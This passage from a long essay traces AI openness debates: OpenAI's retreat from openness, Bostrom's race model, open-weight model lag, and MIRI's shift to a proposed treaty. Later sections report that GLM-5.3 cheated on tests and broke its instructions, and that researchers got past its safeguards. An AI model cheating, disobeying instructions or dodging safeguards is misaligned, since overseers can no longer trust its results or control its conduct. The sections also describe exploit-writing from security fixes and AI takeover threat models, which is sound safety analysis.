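Goertzel and Pitt had made a similar case for open development in 2012, though Musk appears to have reached his version through his fear of Google. The case holds only if the AIs are roughly equal, since a weak AI can't restrain a strong one, and if they do what their owners want. Openness might help equalize them by giving everyone the same software, but only people who can afford similar computers would end up with similar AIs. Openness also doesn't obviously make AIs more likely to do what their owners want.

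The announcement was also meant to recruit researchers. Three days before it, Musk told Altman by email that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for the same people, and Musk remembers the contest with Hassabis over Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, as one of the hardest recruiting battles of his life. Academic researchers like to publish, so a promise of openness was useful for recruiting them, whether or not it improved safety.

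### "Should AI Be Open?"

The best-known criticism came within a week, on Scott Alexander's widely read blog. His post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) opens with an invented history. In 1920 the world's elites fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they pay for research into a bomb that needs no scarce uranium. The physicists find one that anybody can build from Model T engine parts, but a slight mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household so that no tyrant can have a monopoly, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

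Alexander then replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and she will test hers for as long as it takes to be confident. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. People had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if she publishes the principles she has discovered while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral can run them on his supercomputer and launch first, so the least careful person determines when AI is launched.

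The argument depends on a hard takeoff and on AI being difficult to control. Alexander said so, and conceded that OpenAI's model made most sense if AI improved slowly. He complained that Musk and Altman kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were an ordinary tool. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Hibbard twelve years earlier.

He also asked what harms openness was supposed to prevent. If one company dominates a slowly improving technology, competitors may overtake it, as Apple and Google did with Microsoft, or the government can break it up. Poorer people may still have access, because software costs almost nothing to copy. If an AI could overpower a government before the government noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and in that case nobody should give the research to people who would misuse it.

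This dilemma is clever, but it omits the possibility that a company could take five or ten years, without a hard takeoff, to become too useful and too well connected for a government to restrain. Hibbard had worried about roughly this. Alexander's reply was that if Google secretly outgrew the state, Larry Page might make a tolerable ruler, and even a bad ruler would be better than extinction. That is true, but it settles the question only if publication substantially increases the risk of extinction, and his evidence for this was the argument for a hard takeoff.

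He also treated openness as a single choice, unlike Bostrom in his 2017 paper. But Dr. Good could publish her tests and keep her designs private, and even Dr. Amoral might run the tests if they were cheap enough.

### The email of 2 January 2016

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's leaders through a competitor, DeepMind's Hassabis. A court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that Hassabis emailed Musk a link to the post on 2 January 2016 and asked for his counter-arguments. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". An earlier release of the same emails had hidden Hassabis's name.

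Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied the same day. He correctly summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

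This document connects the early debate with a laboratory's policy more directly than any other. An argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed appeared in a blog post, which brought it to Hassabis. It then reached the people who ran OpenAI within about three weeks of OpenAI's launch. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival whose openness was helping it recruit, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sutskever seems to have judged it on its merits.

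Still, OpenAI's founders were privately considering limits on openness before the post appeared. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious, and would keep discussing which work to open-source. On 20 November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Three weeks later he publicly promised, in an interview with Levy, that everything would be available to everyone, and did not mention these reservations.

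By March 2016 OpenAI was prepared to say some of this publicly. In a draft answer to a fact-checker at *Wired*, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording.

### Billions of dollars a year

The founders first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. In its public response to his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, in total roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

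Early in 2017 OpenAI's founders estimated how much computing power an AGI might need and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a charity. Microsoft had already offered them $60 million of computing for $10 million, in a draft agreement of September 2016 that also committed OpenAI to help promote Microsoft's products. The discount was useful but small compared with the new estimate.

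OpenAI's account of its funding moves from donors to investors without mentioning any request to a government or any refusal. OpenAI was trying to show that it had no alternative to a for-profit company, and a refusal would have helped its case, so the omission is weak evidence against the story that Washington turned it down. Someone may have asked informally, but the founders' emails from 2015 show that they planned on private money from the beginning.

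In late 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him in September that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had used this argument against Google, and his partners were right that it applied to any owner. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018 when the others refused.

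OpenAI says it created a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit in March 2019. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first investors, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI had meanwhile set out a new publishing policy in its Charter of April 2018. It said that it released most of its AI research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI also promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The Charter mentioned the need for "substantial resources", but not as a reason for secrecy.

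GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was the first serious test. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it but released only the smallest version, about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two Brown University graduates had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

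The episode suggests that the safety concern was sincere, because OpenAI had no product to protect and gave the model away after looking for harm and finding little. The episode also shows that a developer gains little time by withholding a model that others can afford to rebuild.

In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and size in a paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model over the internet. It said that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, design, training data, training method and amount of computing, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever said in an interview that month that competition was so far the more important reason, but that he expected safety to become as important.

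Competition had just become much fiercer. The LessWrong review says OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. About five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He had warned Musk in 2016 that openness was dangerous. OpenAI had since become less open, as he had advised, but it was moving faster than ever and putting his own company under pressure.

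The safety argument and the cost of computing both made OpenAI less open. The safety argument appeared in the plans of 2015 and the email of January 2016, before OpenAI had investors, so OpenAI can't have invented it to please them. But in the email it was an argument for becoming less open gradually, as AGI approached. The cost of computing led OpenAI to sell a product and take on shareholders, which made it profitable to be less open immediately, whether or not AGI was near.

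The two reasons also support different kinds of secrecy. Fear of Dr. Amoral is a good reason to keep weights and training methods off the internet, but a poor reason to keep them from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI did not announce outside assessors working inside the company until November 2026. Government money might have removed OpenAI's need to please investors, but if the company believed Sutskever's email, it would still have stopped publishing at some point.

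### The company and the lawsuit in 2026

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says Microsoft owns 27 per cent and other investors and employees own 47 per cent, which leaves about 26 per cent for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. That stake alone would not give the Foundation control of the company, but it has control through its power to appoint the directors. The same analysis describes the company as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

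By the time Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, he had founded a competing company, xAI. He accused OpenAI of betraying the charity to which he had given $38 million. The case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They decided he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and he had three years to sue. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment on 18 May. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge expected an appeal to be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported.

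The jurors never got past the first question on their form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. The emails favour OpenAI on openness, because Musk agreed in writing ("Yup") that it need not share its science. He was not agreeing to anything about profit, but in 2017 he too had wanted a for-profit company, with himself in charge. Altman had promised the public that everything would be available to everyone, but the public was not a party to the case.

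At the time of the verdict, OpenAI was preparing to go public by the end of the year at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A listed company has to tell investors a good deal about its finances and business risks, but it does not have to publish its models or explain how it trained them.

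## Open-weight models and whether openness makes a race more dangerous

While OpenAI was becoming more secretive, other developers began releasing the weights of their models for free. The best of these open-weight models now match the best commercial models of a few months earlier. Alexander and OpenAI's founders could only imagine this situation when they disagreed about openness in 2015, but events since then allow a partial check on who was right.

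Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness is the best source of predictions to check, because he spelled out each step of his reasoning. He divided the danger from very advanced AI into a control problem, how to make a system do what its designers intend, and a political problem, how to get the system's owners to use it for the common good. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas as soon as possible. He thought openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, making the race closer and involving more outsiders.

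### Faster progress

Publication spreads existing techniques at once, because one person can use a program or an idea without leaving less of it for others. Over a longer period, it might discourage investment, because a company earns less from an idea that its competitors can use for free. But companies would still have some reasons to invest, since doing original research helps their staff understand other people's research, and a company can give away software and sell support for it. Bostrom's best guess was that one laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress somewhat, but he could not tell what effect a law requiring openness would have.

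Whether faster AI progress is good depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon, if it could greatly extend their lives. Those who give future generations equal weight will worry more about extinction, and faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers tend to publish anyway, so a general move towards openness would help them less than everyone else. Bostrom gave these considerations little weight because he expected openness to change the date of advanced AI only modestly.

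### A closer race

Bostrom was much more worried about competition. If every project has the same algorithms, the leader can be ahead only in computing power and data, and more projects will be close behind. In his example, part of the control mechanism can be built only after the rest of the AI works, and building it takes six months. A project with a two-year lead can stop and do this work, but one with a three-month lead will lose it halfway through, possibly to a team that skips the work. With more teams near the front, it is more likely that at least one will skip it.

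A safety method may also make the AI perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big lead could accept the slowdown while it looked for a better method or negotiated with its rivals. In a close race, that slowdown could put the developer behind.

Openness helps with the political problem because it makes it harder for one small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which was Musk's stated reason for OpenAI. But Bostrom feared that a world with many independent powers could not stop every one of them from using a cheap, destructive technology, such as an engineered microbe. He also doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would keep the occasional bad one in check. AIs built from the same published code may share the same flaw, and they might not act for humans at all. He pointed out that competition among modern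 humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Openness could help either governments and rich companies or small, little-known groups, depending on what is holding back AGI. If the bottleneck is computing power, publishing the algorithms favours governments and rich companies. If enough computing power is already available and only one insight is missing, a small group could add it to the published work and win the race.

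### What outsiders contribute

Publication lets outsiders work on safety, but it also lets them work on making AI more powerful. Bostrom suggested that safety might gain more. Developers can easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe, but they will notice if it isn't very capable because it will fail at its tasks. Outsiders also don't profit from the product, so they have relatively more reason to work on safety, which benefits everyone.

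He called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else, because a rival that copies a safety method becomes more careful without catching up. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and about who controls it, because a competitor that expects to share in another's success has less reason to rush. Companies could strengthen that expectation by owning shares in each other. He was less sure about openness on what a project's AI can do. It would help society prepare and help a government judge when to take over a project, but it might also alarm rivals and make them go faster.

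Bostrom thought the timing of openness might matter for code and research. Work published long before advanced AI would probably have spread by the time it became dangerous even without early publication, so a project could start open and close later. OpenAI did roughly this. But a project that can close at any time cannot credibly promise to share AGI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

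Not all safety researchers accepted his emphasis on race dynamics. Krakovna (2016), responding to an early version of the paper in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community. She wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values in a few hands. Goertzel's case for open development began from the same fear.

### The race model

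Bostrom had earlier helped to put the argument about competition into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first true AI, using these definitions:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
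- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by only one point, so when μ is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks, and the race is safer.

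In the model's equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. To beat that score, the follower would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were more careful and chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score only 0.2, and the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for losing.

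If the leader publishes its methods and the follower's capability rises to 0.65, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. To win, the follower would need a safety level below 0.05, which would make its expected outcome less than 0.05. It gets 0.05 by losing, so this is again an equilibrium. The chance of disaster has risen from 60 to 90 per cent. At full enmity it would have risen from 80 to 95 per cent. The follower's expected outcome has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05, even though it is now better at building AI.

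Publication might also reduce enmity between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to do this. In the example, the lead has shrunk to a quarter of what it was, so enmity would also have to fall to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, to keep the leader as careful as before. The model doesn't show whether sharing would reduce enmity that much.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know less about each other. With capabilities between 0 and 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

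| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

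In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing would only slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting them. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full information is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Still, the result is a reason for caution about publishing capabilities, which companies now do with every release.

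These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity between companies or convert a three-month lead into a number on the model's scale. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but some safety work also improves the product, since customers dislike an AI that ignores instructions. The model also leaves out governments, which could punish a reckless team. It does show how a smaller lead can make every team behave worse even if none of them is malicious.

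### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead of closed models over open-weight ones with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

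The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew daily, as it always does between releases. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130, so Raschka's examples since 2024 show no steady trend.

Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in hacking skills in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, down from six to ten through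 most of 2025. The US government's testers, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), matched that model with closed ones released four months earlier on hacking and six months earlier overall.

These figures may be too low for two reasons. First, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have had better models in private before they released them. Second, the measured lag depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

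A lead of three to seven months is close to the six months in Bostrom's example, and on the general index the lead is only about half of that. But openness is only partly responsible, since closed companies are also close to each other. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model for security work was beating Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests, and neither company had given the other its weights.

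Open weights also differ from the openness Bostrom mostly discussed. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi gets a finished product they can adapt, but usually not the training data. The makers of Switzerland's Apertus are among the few developers who publish theirs. Releasing weights lets many more people use near-frontier AI. It does less to help a competitor build the next model, though engineers can learn from it.

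### Who uses them

In November 2026, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American businesses of every size were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

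The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer support, coding and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the committees' finding that Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb runs it on servers in the United States and has not paid a Chinese developer for it.

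The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The comparison is partly right, because companies build products around a model and would need months to replace it. But nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on an American server. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, since the developer can't change or withdraw a model that a business relies on. The committees' stronger worry is that a model may behave harmfully in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Having the weights doesn't remove this worry, since they don't reveal a model's values.

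The House Homeland Security Committee found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help China's leading developers sustain heavy losses. If so, China's government is helping to pay for models that American companies use for free. Foreigners can inspect and change these models but have no say in what the developers build next.

### Research by outsiders

AISI writes that some safety research, including some by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers with the weights can watch the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer, and change some of them to see what happens. They can also retrain the model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Companies that sell access over the internet normally show customers only the answers.

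Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's consent. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them. The security company Irregular tested its successor, GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model carried out multistage attacks in some tests and broke its instructions in others.

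Outsiders could do many of these tests on a closed model through a paid account, and some do. Having the weights also lets them look inside a model and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. This supports Bostrom's view that outsiders help with safety, but it is weak evidence that openness improves safety more than it advances capability. Thousands of programmers improve and adapt open models for business, while far fewer people study their dangers.

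### Documented and demonstrated harm

The House Homeland Security Committee describes a serious case of misuse in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public accounts cited by the committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that open weights have reached people who carry out major attacks, though this attacker might have succeeded without them.

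Experiments have gone further than the known crimes. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, ran a controlled test in which they gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six versions of Firefox. The model worked out the flaws and wrote attacks that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim opened a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

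In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company added filters for risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple methods that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells Claude, but Z.ai's critics had already pointed out that a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that others have downloaded and altered.

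### Measuring the added risk

Defenders of open weights argue that people should judge each release by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model only deprives honest users of it. Axios noted in June that researchers could find many of the same software flaws without advanced models like Mythos. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that restricting one closed model no longer made much difference. Baptista and Chen also report Z.ai's view that volunteers and small security teams need good defensive tools as much as the partners of a few closed companies do.

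This is the right comparison, since a release can't be blamed for harm that would have happened anyway, but people often make it badly. An expert may be able to find a flaw by hand, but that doesn't mean an untrained person with $1,000 can. Price matters too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Anthropic's models, and so may not need the best model.

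A closed model of equal ability is also a poor baseline for judging the added risk of an open one if the closed model refuses harmful requests. Its developer can watch for suspicious use, ban customers and fix safeguards when someone bypasses them. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights.

Comparing each new open model only with the last one can also understate the total added danger. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully claim to have added very little, but after ten releases the total may be large. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, as would asking whether defenders are ready for the new model.

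The best answer to the claim that restrictions are pointless is that they give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that the open model GLM-5.3 had comparable skill at building attacks. The restriction had given defenders about five months, which was useful even if everybody knew a similar open model was coming. However, the Firefox experiment shows that finding a flaw protects nobody until users receive the fix.

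Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as its critics at Anthropic acknowledge. A fair comparison would count the added benefit to defenders the same way as the added risk. Nobody has yet measured both well enough to say which is larger.

### Bostrom's predictions and the record

Bostrom expected openness to put near-frontier AI in more hands, and it has. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of China's AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of closed models.

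He also expected computing power and data to matter more when everyone had the same algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the difference between leading models, and Axios quotes a security company's chief executive who argues that American firms stay ahead because they have the most chips and data. Both fit his expectation well. But the same thing might have happened under secrecy. The House Homeland Security Committee accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If the committee is right, some of the catching up came from closed models that anyone could pay to use.

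His doubts about reversible openness have held up. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Downloaded copies will remain free, but their users can't be sure of getting the next version.

The evidence on pausing is mixed. Anthropic restricted a model for months and Z.ai delayed one for two weeks, so competition has not made every delay impossible. But Bostrom was writing about a developer that stops making its AI more capable, and these companies only delayed releases. His prediction about safety methods that slow a system is even harder to check. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse dangerous tasks could mean that Z.ai cut corners to keep up, but Z.ai also had little reason to perfect safeguards that any user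 could remove.

We can't test Bostrom's main worry against the record, because nobody has built a superintelligence. We don't know whether controlling one would require a six-month pause, or whether several would restrain each other. The South Korean thefts and the Firefox attacks concern people misusing a tool, so they are little evidence about an AI that its own developer can't control.

He also paid little attention to governments competing to be the most open. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the US House chairmen responded by recommending an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress has been considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An agreement to keep the most dangerous weights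 private would need both governments to take part, but each is now trying to get more of the world to download its own country's models.

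## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move from secrecy to a proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to agree to a worldwide ban on training more powerful general-purpose models, whether open or closed. In 2001, when it was called the Singularity Institute, it argued against regulators and review boards. For most of the time in between, it tried to solve the safety problem itself.

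### The 2013 strategy

Yudkowsky explained this plan to Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who all doubted it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky's view that civilisation was not dealing with Friendly AI and probably never would, so the institute should "just go do it" by recruiting people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding enough money to pay them. As a charity, the institute relied on donors for that money.

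Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to a careless AGI project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser, who was also there, guessed that the quickest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs, with an architecture no safety-minded designer would choose. Amodei doubted that opaque neural networks would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was willing to put a well-understood vision system into a Friendly AI, but was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a system already built without it.

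Muehlhauser's guess fits the large language models of the 2020s fairly well, and it shows a weakness in the strategy. If the quickest route is unsafe, a careful project needs a long lead or a way to slow everyone else down, and MIRI had neither.

### Research undisclosed by default

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new work. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The research aimed at what he called "deconfusion", or understanding a subject well enough to stop talking nonsense about it.

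MIRI kept its research secret partly because a theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and does not make computers faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning that can. He thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

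Another reason for secrecy was that some researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also thought that writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few readers. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, and said most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

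Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for. Bostrom had favoured publishing safety methods that revealed little else, but Soares argued that MIRI could not tell in advance which methods those were. That worry is reasonable, but his evidence that secrecy made research faster came from the researchers' own impressions, which the policy prevented outsiders from checking.

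He also conceded that if deep learning was already close to AGI, the danger of helping AI developers mattered less, because they would not need MIRI's theory. That case now looks more relevant.

### Yudkowsky on closed projects in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions online from an invited, anonymous group. He wanted the large laboratories to become more secretive too, arguing that every publication shortened the time left before AGI and that researchers published because their pay and reputation depended on it. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in small sealed groups, keep their results to themselves and still be promoted. Secrecy within a whole company would not be enough, he said, because 150 employees who all knew something would let it slip to friends or take it with them when they left.

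He also thought it would be too late for a developer to stop publishing when AGI was near, as Sutskever had suggested OpenAI do, because rivals would already have almost everything they needed and could catch up in about three months.

Secrecy could only delay AGI, and Yudkowsky did not know how to use the extra time. He said that even a few major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He feared that a campaign to frighten the public would persuade officials to build their own AGI first, and he thought a government project would be even more hopeless than DeepMind. Eighteen months later, he called for a worldwide shutdown.

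### The call for a shutdown

Yudkowsky had given up hope of a technical solution first. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" for MIRI. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he wrote that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

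On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). An open letter that day called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky considered a pause better than nothing but did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted to "shut it all down". In the article, he also asked allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. He had described much the same risk in 2021, but assumed then that no government would accept it.

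MIRI explained its change of policy in 2024. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, but noted that the release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported more pessimism about the technical problem and more hope, "relatively speaking", for agreements between governments. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated that the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the research.

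Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* doubted that the book would spur governments to act.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, says that members of both houses of Congress had asked for specific proposals. Yudkowsky had made the same demand of Hibbard in 2003. Like Hibbard, MIRI began its answer by admitting that it was not an expert on policy.

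### The draft agreement

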